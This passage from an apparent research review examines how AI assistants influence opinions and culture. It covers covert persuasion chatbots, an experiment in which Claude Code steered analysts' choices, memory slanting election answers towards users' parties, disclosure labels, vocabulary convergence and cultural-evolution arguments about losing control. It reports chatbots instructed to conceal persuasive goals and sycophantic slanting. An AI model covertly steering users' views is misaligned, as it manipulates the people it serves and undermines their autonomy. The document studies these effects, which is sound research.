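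Chance can't explain the gap either. With three groups of equal size, the margin of error on the covert effect would be about ±0.09 SD, or about ±0.06 SD if people's earlier answers accounted for half the variation. The true effect could therefore be zero or about three times the estimate, but it is very unlikely to be near 0.36 SD.

### Comparing the chatbot with X's feed

Gauthier and colleagues found that turning on X's ranked feed for about seven weeks moved political views by 0.12 SD. That is three and a half times the estimated effect of a chatbot built to persuade, though nobody is known to have designed the feed for that purpose. But the plausible range for the feed, 0.04 to 0.21 SD, overlaps with the likely range for the chatbot, so it is uncertain which has the larger effect.

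The experiments also differed in what they measured and whom they studied. Gauthier and colleagues used an index of views on policy and current news, and their result comes from active X users who had earlier chosen the chronological feed. The chatbot experiment concerned one economic policy. Changing a person's feed alters the posts she sees every time she opens the app, whereas the covert chatbot argued only when its subject came up.

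The control groups differ too. Control participants in the chatbot experiment also used a chatbot, so the 0.034 SD is the effect of adding covert arguments to an ordinary assistant. Any influence the ordinary assistant itself had would be present in both groups and cancel out.

The 0.12 SD shift on X doesn't measure steering accuracy because nobody declared an intended direction there, whereas the covert chatbot had one chosen for each participant.

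### Suggestions and summaries

An assistant can influence people without arguing with them. In experiments published in *Science Advances* in 2026, a writing assistant gave about 2,500 participants biased suggestions as they wrote, and their attitudes moved towards the suggestions despite warnings about the bias. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) also cites work in which opinionated writing help changed both what people wrote and their attitudes afterwards.

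A study in *PNAS Nexus* the same year compared a chatbot's default summaries of historical events with Wikipedia's accounts. The summaries influenced readers' opinions even without a persuasive conversation. Kalla's design would not detect this kind of influence because his control group also received a chatbot's default answers.

Several things could explain why suggestions and summaries worked where covert argument barely did. The simplest is exposure. Everyone who used the biased writing assistant received suggestions on the study's subject, while users of the covert chatbot might go weeks without mentioning the policy. Researchers also tend to measure the effect of a writing task or a text soon afterwards, before the effect can fade much.

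In ordinary use, people may also have weaker opinions to defend, or none. The covert chatbot always argued against an opinion the participant already held. Someone reading a summary of an unfamiliar strike or revolution may have no opinion yet, and will probably form one from whichever details the summary includes. She could reject a weak argument, but it is hard to notice that a summary has left out a fact she never knew.

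Writing with an assistant may shift people further, because a person who accepts a suggested sentence puts its view into her own essay and may come to see that view as hers.

### Following an assistant's lead at work

An Anthropic experiment shows how strongly an assistant can influence people who rely on it to do a job, according to OBOZ.UA's *Чи може ШІ маніпулювати нашими рішеннями*. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to evaluate an imaginary farming cooperative's advice scheme. They had to make four technical decisions, such as how to measure productivity and how to weight the data. Each decision had two defensible options.

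A coin toss determined which option each analyst's assistant argued for. The assistant had instructions not to distort the data and to give way if the evidence supported the other option. The analysts didn't know about the coin toss.

The analysts chose the option their assistant favoured 86 per cent of the time. Because of the coin toss, they would have done so about half the time if the assistant had no influence. The assistant's support therefore raised an option's chance of being chosen by 72 percentage points, from 14 to 86 per cent. When analysts already leaned one way, they changed their decision 60 per cent of the time if the assistant favoured the other option, compared with 6 per cent if it agreed.

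The effect was much smaller on the final recommendation about whether to extend the scheme to every farm. Of the analysts, 54 per cent recommended extending it when the assistant's advice was in favour and 36 per cent when it was against, a difference of 18 points. By then the analysts had calculated the results and could compare them with a threshold the cooperative had set, although the assistant's earlier advice may have affected those calculations.

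Most analysts had little at stake in how to weight an imaginary farm survey. The researchers had also made the assistants' leanings unusually strong to measure their influence. Still, 52 per cent of the analysts considered the final recommendation more their own than the AI's. If companies and governments use assistants with the same leanings, analysts who believe they are working independently could make the same choices.

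### Election answers from people's own accounts

Princeton CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test of ordinary ChatGPT accounts in the last days before the US midterm elections in November. A browser extension sent election questions through the accounts of 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. It sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user switched on and twice with it off. Two other LLMs then rated how far each answer favoured either party, without being told which answers had used memory.

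Memory moved the answers 0.10 SD towards the user's own party. This is a shift in the slant of the answers, so it isn't comparable with the 0.034 SD or 0.12 SD shifts in people's views. With memory, 19 per cent of answers were at least one point closer to the user's party on a seven-point scale, and 14 per cent were at least one point further away. ChatGPT's tone and the politics of its sources didn't change noticeably, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised. For Democrats, the share of answers that named the Republican candidate first fell from 56 per cent without memory to 48 per cent with it.

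These results are preliminary, and the shift among Republicans alone could be due to chance. But the direction fits Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that a matching profile makes models more likely to agree with the user inappropriately. An assistant that slants its answers towards what each user already believes might push Democrats and Republicans slightly further apart, rather than move both to a position somebody chose.

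In this test, ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Recommendations were much more common in a Yale study, reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, that let people talk to chatbots at length. The study included about 2,500 weekly chatbot users in 35 states, and 36 per cent asked for help choosing a Senate candidate. Once users had shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79 per cent of conversations and Claude in 40 per cent.

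The most likely explanation for the difference is that the Yale participants could explain their positions and ask follow-up questions, while the Princeton extension sent fixed questions. A recommendation that matches a voter's stated views may simply help her act on them. The Yale researchers didn't measure whether the recommendations were accurate or biased, so we can't tell from their study how often a chatbot recommended the wrong candidate.

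### Why it is hard to get people to listen

Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them.

AI makes the conversation with a voter almost free, but campaigns still have to pay to reach people, which limits how much they can save. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that chatbot persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for traditional campaign methods. At those rates, a campaign with $1 million would persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of about 10,000. That gain is modest, though it could matter in a close race.

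The estimate comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). In one experiment, participants recruited through an online survey panel either watched a video of a person explaining a position or talked to a chatbot that argued for one. The topics were the minimum wage, college tuition for illegal immigrants and transgender people's use of toilets. The videos lasted between 30 seconds and a minute, while the conversations could last more than eight minutes. Few voters would spend that much time on a campaign without being paid. If chatbots persuaded only half as many people outside the experiments as the estimate assumes, the cost would rise to between $96 and $150 per voter, and chatbots would lose their advantage over traditional methods.

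One Democratic firm sent over 3 million AI-powered text messages during the 2026 campaign and had more than 35,000 conversations with voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. That is about one conversation for every 86 messages. If each message went to a different voter, and each conversation moved its participant by 10 points on a 100-point scale, as in the large experiments, the average shift among everyone the firm texted would be about 0.12 points. The people who reply may also be those who already like the candidate.

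A campaign might gain more from what voters tell its chatbot than from any minds it changes. CBS News reports that campaigns can receive full transcripts of the conversations, which would help them learn what people in a district care about.

Distrust is another obstacle. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) cites earlier studies which found that people who distrust AI are less persuaded by it. Rival messages are a third obstacle. In most persuasion experiments, participants hear one side for ten minutes and then answer a survey. In everyday life, a voter who has just heard 25 facts in favour of a tax may hear the case against it from her brother that evening, or ask another chatbot. Kalla's participants were exposed to such rival influences for eight weeks, so his experiment is a more realistic test than one that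 ends with the conversation.

### What the 2026 elections can show

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency now had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible. He finds no evidence of such effects and concludes that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a more cautious version of the same conclusion and stresses that it is hard to know how persuasive current systems are.

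The midterms provide some evidence for this. Campaigns and their backers spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). More than 90 per cent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Foreign influence campaigns also struggled to find an audience. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from their own circles.

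However, these results are weak evidence about AI assistants. A generated video ad can't answer a voter's questions, as an assistant can. Polls had predicted a Democratic victory, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the ads. Election results can rule out AI persuasion that swings tens of millions of votes, but a one-point shift would be almost impossible to separate from everything else that affects an election.

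A small average shift can still matter in a close election. Princeton CITP cites a Pew survey in which 8 per cent of American adults had used AI for election information. If an assistant's owner had it argue for one side with all of them, and it moved each of them by 21 points, as the open conversation did in Kalla's experiment, support across the population would change by about 1.7 points (0.08 × 21), which is more than the margin in some elections. This is an extreme assumption, because choosing a candidate is more closely tied to party than choosing a policy, and users would probably notice that the assistant was taking sides.

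### Labels and warnings

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI. Disclosure alone seems to do little to reduce persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. It moved people by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. Almost everyone knew they were talking to an AI, and 29.5 per cent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Labels on written arguments were no more effective at reducing persuasion in a study of 1,601 Americans described in Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work*, even though over 90 per cent of participants believed the labels.

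A third group in the British experiment saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal its goal. The chatbot moved this group by only 6.3 points. All three groups had already heard that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy, so learning about the chatbot's method and concealment seems to have reduced the shift. People who saw the instructions also became more willing to support penalties against the campaign.

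A brief lesson in AI literacy can have a similar effect without revealing a particular chatbot's instructions. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, Orchinik and Rand warned some people that LLMs can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Those people changed their views 48 per cent less than people who weren't warned, and the warning didn't clearly reduce their trust in AI generally. In the second experiment, also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no clear difference.

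The warning may have reduced persuasion by more than 48 per cent. The chatbot usually argued against people's initial answers, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time even if nobody argues with them. Some of the change in the group without a warning was therefore probably not due to persuasion, and a warning couldn't have prevented it. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

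Warnings don't reduce every kind of influence. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), telling people that an AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken its effect on their belief in conspiracy theories. The researchers planned the first of their two experiments to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of the effect, so they would probably have noticed protection as strong as that in the policy experiments. Telling the AI to persuade without facts or arguments did weaken the effect.

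A plausible reason is that a warning prompts people to look for opposing arguments. They can usually find good ones on housing policy, but often can't when the AI is arguing against a conspiracy theory, so even a suspicious listener who examines its evidence may find it convincing. This would be good news, because warnings would mostly block arguments that shouldn't persuade people. But the writing experiments in *Science Advances* fit this explanation less well, since people's attitudes shifted despite the warnings. The labels and warning in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues also made no clear difference. A suggested sentence or a flattering description of a novel may be hard to argue against because it contains no explicit argument.

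This adds another unknown for someone trying to steer opinion accurately. The same chatbot can have half as much effect on a user who has seen a warning as on one who hasn't, and the operator may not know which users have seen one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also point out that people could get used to such disclosures, so the protection might not last.

### Companions and daily advisers

The best reply to the argument about attention is that people already give assistants their attention. A campaign has to pay to reach a voter, but a woman who asks the same chatbot for advice every evening comes to it herself, and she may even raise the topic by asking which candidate to vote for. Some people also use chatbots as companions, and may care about what a companion says in a way they would never care about a campaign's text messages.

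Companies can also prolong this attention. *When History Overrides Intent* cites research in which AI companions made emotional appeals when users said goodbye, which kept them talking for longer. It also cites a study in which users saw some manipulative behaviour as ordinary help. Both findings concern engagement and how users see the chatbot, rather than users' preferences.

Kalla's experiment partly tests the reply, because participants used their chatbot for eight weeks. They gave it their attention, but perhaps not to the subject it was meant to argue about. A companion could bring up politics more often, but a user who wanted sympathy after a bad day might resent that, and the company would risk losing the attention it hoped to exploit.

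How much repeated conversations could achieve depends on whether their effects add up. Suppose an assistant has one persuasive conversation with its user each month, each adds 10 points, and 40 per cent of the accumulated shift survives until the next. Just after a conversation, the total would approach

$$\frac{10}{1 - 0.4} \approx 16.7 \text{ points}$$

and it would fall to about 6.7 before the next one. On these assumptions, the assistant could maintain a sizeable shift for years but could not keep increasing it. The true limit could be higher, because the part of a shift that survives the first month seems to fade more slowly. It could also be lower, because the tenth conversation would have fewer new facts to offer than the first.

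The long-run evidence, including the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, mostly covers people who had a single session, so it doesn't settle this. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025) followed people for up to eighteen weeks after a dialogue with GPT-3.5 about free trade or legal markets in kidneys, and most of the changes remained after one week. A direct test would randomly assign the position an AI companion takes, let people use it for a year, and measure their preferences again several months after they stop.

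## How is AI already changing writing, speech and taste across populations?

Hundreds of millions of people have talked to chatbots since late 2022, and researchers can look for traces of this in what people write and say. The clearest traces are single words, such as "delve", "showcase" and "meticulous", which early versions of ChatGPT used far more often than people did.

### Counting the papers an LLM helped to write

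*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) estimated that LLMs had processed at least 10 per cent of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) got much higher figures with a newer method in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. They analysed 1,194,287 full papers using 379 marker words. To estimate how common each word would have been in 2025 without LLMs, they drew a straight line through its frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to 2025.

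In December 2025, for example, 50 per cent of abstracts contained the word "these", while the earlier trend predicted 33 per cent. The extra 17 points must come from the 67 per cent of abstracts that would not otherwise have contained the word. If $q$ is the observed frequency and $p$ the expected one, the share of abstracts with LLM help is at least

$$\frac{q - p}{1 - p} = \frac{0.50 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 0.25$$

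Searching for any word from a large set raises the minimum estimate of how many papers involved LLM help, because an LLM-edited paper will almost certainly contain at least one of the words. By this method, 89 per cent of papers showed signs of LLM help in December 2025.

A paper counts towards the 89 per cent even if only one paragraph was edited with an LLM, so the figure isn't the share of text that LLMs wrote. For random 255-word passages, the figure was 68 per cent in discussion sections and 32 per cent in methods sections. The method also counts authors who have only picked up LLM vocabulary, though Holzwarth and colleagues think this effect is small. Their estimates roughly agree with surveys of researchers.

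For all of 2025, the estimate was 37 per cent for countries where most people are native English speakers and 72 per cent for other countries. Before 2023, authors in those other countries used the marker words much less often, but by 2025 the two groups used them about equally, so their published English has become more alike. But a Korean biologist who asks an LLM to polish her draft may still write and speak as she did before when she works without it.

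### From papers to podcasts

Speech is a better test than writing of whether people have absorbed LLM-style words. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that such words, including "significant", were becoming more common in machine-learning talks as well as in papers. But conference speakers often prepare what they say, perhaps with an LLM.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied podcasts in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, which they have since extended to April 2026. They kept only episodes with conversation that sounded unscripted, judging partly by hesitations and corrections. This left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours.

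Words come in and out of fashion regardless, so the researchers used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT. For "delve", they combined the frequencies of words that ChatGPT neither overused nor underused, so that the combination matched the frequency of "delve" over the six years before ChatGPT's release. They excluded words close in meaning, because people who say "delve" more often may say those words less. The combined frequency after the release was their estimate of how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT.

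Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44 per cent more science and technology episodes than the blend predicted (plausible range 22 to 63). The researchers repeated the procedure for 100 comparison words, and none diverged as much from its own blend. Use of "delve" rose about 30 per cent in education and business podcasts and fell slightly in sports podcasts.

Other words followed the same pattern. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts relative to their blends. The researchers repeated the analysis using 28 false, earlier release dates for ChatGPT and found no such rise. This is strong evidence that ChatGPT caused the change, rather than picking up words that were already becoming popular.

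An experiment with 496 people shows how chatbots could change the words people use. Each person played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that researchers had randomly assigned to use one of two synonyms consistently, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud for an imaginary human partner. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the other word 23 per cent. When asked which word they would rather use, they picked the chatbot's in 63 per cent of cases. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

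This is a small preference shift by the definition used here, because people ranked one word above another. But they took the test minutes after the game, and few people care whether they say "mug" or "cup".

### The fall of "delve"

The use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then fell. In the last six months of the data, it was 15 per cent below the predicted level in science and technology podcasts and 35 per cent below it in a general sample (plausible range 7 to 57 per cent).

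Yakura and colleagues suggest that use of "delve" fell because people learned to recognise it as a sign of AI writing and began to avoid it, and because OpenAI changed its models. When GPT-3.5 edited scientific abstracts, the odds of finding "delve" were about 380 times as high as in the human originals. The odds were 40 times as high with GPT-4o and slightly lower than in the originals with GPT-5.

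At first, people probably said "delve" less more because they were avoiding it than because chatbots had stopped using it so often. The decline in speech began around the free release of GPT-4o, which still greatly overused the word. If people had only stopped hearing it from chatbots, its use should have returned to normal rather than dropping below it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common, perhaps because fewer people associate them with AI.

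### Measuring how alike two texts are

Word counts can't show whether people's ideas are becoming more alike. For that, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. They then calculate the cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

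The top of the fraction is the same sum of products as in matrix factorisation, and the bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. If one story has the vector (3, 4) and another (4, 3), their similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A third story with the vector (4, −3) has a similarity of 0 to the first. Real embeddings often have thousands of numbers. The score reflects subject, tone and format as well as ideas, so it means little without a suitable comparison.

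### Better stories that are more alike

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this question, in which 293 people were asked to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, and others could ask GPT-4 for one starting idea or for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI.

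Stories by writers who could get five ideas from an AI scored 8.1 per cent higher for novelty than stories by writers who worked alone. They also scored 9.0 per cent higher for usefulness, which included whether the story could become a publishable book. Writers who had done poorly on a creativity test gained the most, while those who had scored highest gained almost nothing.

But the stories also became more alike, probably because writers stayed close to the ideas GPT-4 gave them. On a scale from 0 to 100, each story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points when writers were given one idea and 0.72 when they were given five. These increases are small, but they are about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among the unaided stories.

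The loss of variety may be larger when AI writes the whole text. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added two to eight times as much to collective diversity as GPT-4 essays did.

This convergence may also be avoidable. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 plots that an AI generated using ten different personas. The results suggest that stories converge because everyone uses the same AI with the same setup, rather than because AI ideas are always alike.

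Convergence also occurs outside writing. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites a study of 52,000 chess players, in which those who used AI analysis improved but the players as a whole settled on more similar openings. Some of that convergence may come from players learning which openings work. Convergence in fiction is harder to explain as learning, because a story has no equivalent of a winning move.

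### When autocomplete suggests pizza

An AI can also pull one group's writing towards another's. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. Some people in each group received short suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. It often suggested pizza and sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

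The AI suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans. They sometimes described even Indian food and festivals as an outsider might. They also relied on the AI more than the Americans did, taking 53 per cent of their text from suggestions, compared with 42 per cent.

When GPT-4o supplies half of everyone's text, some convergence is almost automatic. The experiment didn't test whether the Indian participants kept writing this way without the suggestions. An essay that names pizza as a favourite food also doesn't show that its writer's taste has changed. She may have accepted the suggestion to save typing, since participants with suggestions finished about a third faster. Biased suggestions did shift attitudes in the *Science Advances* experiments, but there is no comparable evidence about taste in food.

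### Do different models give the same answers?

Different models often give similar answers, so using a wide range of them might not do much to reduce the effect of their habits. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended questions based on real requests and collected 50 answers per question from each model. The average similarity between answers from the same model was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases, and between different models it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success.

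In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that these numbers are high partly because any two sensible answers to the same question will share a subject and a format. Answers to unrelated questions score only about 0.1, but answers to the same question that expressed different ideas still had a typical similarity of about 0.7. Between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs scored above 0.8, so a score that high can't show that two answers share an idea. Some convergence remained, because the models' answers as a whole passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs did.

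Fifteen newer models compared time to a river in 80.5 per cent of answers when asked for a metaphor about it. People have made that comparison since ancient Greece, so nobody can say whether the models are unusually repetitive without human answers to the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but gave up because they suspected that most submissions came from LLMs.

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared 22 models with 102 people on standard creativity tests, such as listing unusual uses for a fork. Individually, the models matched or beat people, but their answers were much more alike than people's were, even when the comparison included only models from different companies. The answers were short lists, which reduces the risk of mistaking a shared writing style for shared ideas. The models date from 2024 and newer ones may differ,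 but the study is better evidence of convergence than the scores in *Artificial Hivemind*.

How similar AI answers are depends partly on the prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for startling imagery without clichés, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent, though the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. Most users probably don't write such careful prompts.

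### How the models could become more alike, and people with them

Companies train their models on much the same public text, and increasingly on text from other models. Jiang, Chai and colleagues suggest this may cause the similarity, but they can't check because companies keep their training data secret.

Training on human approval can then turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose a model compares time to a river in 40 per cent of its answers, and annotators prefer the river to any other metaphor 55 per cent of the time. Training raises the river's share from $p$ to

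$$p' = \frac{p\,w^{\beta}}{p\,w^{\beta} + (1 - p)}, \qquad w = \frac{0.55}{0.45}$$

where $\beta$ is again the strength of the training. With $\beta = 1$ the share rises to 45 per cent, but with $\beta = 10$ it rises to 83 per cent. The annotators need not dislike the other metaphors. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, propose studying such training as a form of cultural selection, in which people's ratings determine which of a model's traits survive.

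Many people also use the same few models. *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (2025) argues that this could narrow the range of knowledge and ideas across a society. A person who often uses the word "delve" influences her friends, but a chatbot's word choices reach millions of people at once. In a simulation by Yakura and colleagues, a word spread much further from a highly connected source than from an ordinary speaker, and it reached people who had never had contact with the source.

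Finally, what people publish becomes training data. If half the metaphors in the next model's data came from the model above, which uses the river metaphor 83 per cent of the time, and half came from people who use it 40 per cent of the time, the new model would start at about 62 per cent. The same approval training would then raise that to 92 per cent. Yakura and colleagues argue that people have now picked up the models' language habits, so human writing may add less variety to the data than researchers had hoped.

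There is evidence for parts of this loop, but none of these studies traced the whole loop. The loop can also break, as it did with "delve". People turned against the word, and GPT-5 overuses far fewer such words than earlier models did.

### Could personalisation divide a culture instead?

Most of these experiments gave everyone the same model, with no information about the user. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that existing studies cover only a few fixed combinations of AI systems, tasks and users. An assistant with memory of each user could draw on different material for each one, and their work might then diverge.

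Jansson (2026) argues in *The dynamics of cultural systems* that people filter new information by how well it fits what they already believe, and that this can sort them into niches, echo chambers and polarised groups. Recommenders and LLMs now do some of this filtering automatically. The argument is theoretical, but some earlier findings fit it. Spotify's personalised podcasts made listeners more different from one another, and ChatGPT's memory slanted election answers slightly towards the user's own party.

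People's writing styles can become more alike while their opinions move apart, so a study of style and a study of opinion might find opposite trends. For example, two neighbours who disagree about a tax might each ask an assistant for a letter to the local paper. The letters could argue opposite sides in the same tone, with the same structure and many of the same words.

### Did developers intend any of this?

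Nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted podcasters to say "delve" or Indians to write about pizza. Agarwal and colleagues considered telling GPT-4o to give American suggestions but found that it already tended to. Developers do train models to write prose that people approve of, and many scientists use LLMs to make their English sound more fluent. The convergence in scientific English is therefore close to what those scientists wanted, though nobody set a target for the whole literature.

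The word "delve" has disappeared from GPT-5's editing, which is the clearest case in which a developer seems to have acted on a specific habit of a model. Yakura and colleagues infer the developer's role from how the models behave, and the change was to the model's writing rather than to people's speech.

These changes therefore show that AI influences people, but not that anyone can steer that influence accurately. The guessing game comes closer to steering, because researchers chose the words and people adopted them without noticing. A company with a popular chatbot could probably spread a harmless word in the same way, but controlling how far it spread or how long it lasted would be harder. Use of "delve", for example, was up 44 per cent in early 2024 but was no longer at that level by 2026.

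Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* that this kind of problem will grow. AI lets researchers measure a culture more precisely, they say, but makes its future harder to forecast because the same AI is now changing it. They offer this as a theory, by analogy with the uncertainty principle in physics. A good forecast in 2022 of how "delve" would be used would have had to anticipate the effect of a chatbot not yet released, and then the public's reaction to it.

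## Can influence over individuals be turned into control of a culture?

Chatbots led podcasters to say "delve" more often, but nobody had chosen that outcome. Controlling a culture would mean choosing an outcome for a whole population and bringing it about while people continue to influence one another. The best argument that AI could make this possible starts from how cultures change.

### Making, passing on and selecting ideas

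Researchers who study cultural evolution treat recipes, songs, beliefs and customs as competing variants. People produce new variants (variation), others learn them, often with mistakes (transmission), and some spread while others die out (selection). Brinkmann and colleagues argue that AI now acts on all three processes.

Recommenders mainly affect selection. They rank songs and videos, and they also suggest whom to follow on X, date on Tinder or work with on LinkedIn, which changes who learns from whom. Chatbots affect transmission because they pass on what people have written and may alter it.

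The board game Go offers a clear example of AI producing new variants. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it estimated a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. Professional players' decisions had barely improved since 1950, but they improved sharply after AlphaGo. Players copied some of AlphaGo's moves but also began to play moves that neither AlphaGo nor earlier players had used. DeepMind had a large effect on how people play Go but did not choose what that effect would be.

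A company that owned both a popular assistant and a popular feed could act on all three processes at once. It could write thousands of versions of a message, have its assistant bring up the best ones in conversation, and rank supporting posts near the top of the feed. A newspaper owner can print an article but can't rewrite it for each reader or choose which of their friends' opinions they see.

### Culture that needs people less

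Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture has so far depended on people to keep it going. A useful craft or a good way of settling disputes tends to spread because the communities that have it do well, while a practice that ruins its community tends to disappear with it. This limits the damage a practice can do, though imperfectly, since many harmful ideologies have flourished.

AI could weaken that limit by generating and testing stories, slogans and beliefs much faster than people can, and so finding versions that spread well even if they do harm. People would have less time to develop what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural "antibodies", such as the wariness of spam email that people learned slowly. And if AI systems write, pass on and read much of a culture, a version could spread because those systems handle it easily, regardless of its effect on people.

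Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile and hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make even Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, behave like Sydney. The harm was small, and developers now usually adjust their models to prevent this behavior, so they can still suppress a variant they notice and dislike.

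The need to test which variants work weakens the argument about speed, because real people take time to react. Simulated people react instantly, but current simulations are too uniform and exaggerate how much a message will change opinions. Testing could still be fast if millions of users supplied the reactions and each round of variants built on the most effective ones from the last.

Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show that anyone would control the result. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over culture without any person or AI planning it, because competition rewards whoever hands more of the work to AI. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways livelier than ever but marginal in the states around them. They expect AI to give states more influence over culture, but a culture that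 changes faster and depends less on what people want would probably be harder to control.

### One set of songs, eight sets of hits

The best experimental reason to doubt that anyone could steer a culture comes from a website called Music Lab. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) offered 14,341 visitors, most of them young Americans, 48 songs by almost unknown bands. Visitors could listen to any song, rate it and download it for free.

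The site randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to see only the names of the songs and bands. It divided the rest among eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, and random assignment made the visitors similar across worlds.

The worlds ended up with different hits. The song "Lockdown" by 52metro came first in one world and 40th in another, according to *Bit by Bit*, Salganik's book on social research. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among visitors who couldn't see the download counts, so the measure also reflects those visitors' tastes. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

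Success was also more unequal in all eight worlds, where the popular songs took a larger share of the downloads than they did among visitors who saw no counts. The researchers ran the experiment twice. In late 2004, they showed the songs in random order on a grid. In a second run that ended in March 2005, they showed them in a single column sorted by downloads. Sorting made other people's choices harder to ignore, and both the inequality and the differences between worlds increased.

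Some differences between worlds would arise by chance, because each world had only about 700 visitors and roughly 20 downloads per song. To estimate this chance variation, the researchers split the visitors who saw no counts into random halves a thousand times and compared the halves. The worlds differed from one another more than the halves did.

### Why copying makes hits bigger and harder to foresee

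A small example shows how one cause can produce both results. Suppose that songs A and B are equally good and that each visitor downloads one of them. If $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the downloads so far, let the next visitor choose A with probability

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1 + D_A}{2 + D_A + D_B}$$

The first visitor downloads A with probability 1/2. If the first downloads A, the second does so with probability 2/3, and if both do, the third does so with probability 3/4. The probability that all three download A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice as high as if visitors ignored each other. After 100 downloads, every split from 100–0 to 0–100 is equally likely.

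| After 100 downloads of two equally good songs | Visitors ignore each other | Visitors copy each other |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the more popular song | 54% | 75% |
| Average gap in A's share between two worlds | 6 points | 34 points |

Copying turns early luck into a large lead, so one song usually wins by a wide margin, but even someone who knew everything about the songs and the visitors' tastes couldn't predict which one. Salganik and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their experiment, and expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, where there are also critics, advertising and friends who talk to each other.

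The winner becomes much easier to predict once the process is under way. In this example, if A leads by 7 downloads to 3, it has an 89 per cent chance of being ahead in the long run. *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market* (Ormerod and Glass, 2009) presents a rule for identifying Music Lab's eventual winners early and reports considerable success with it.

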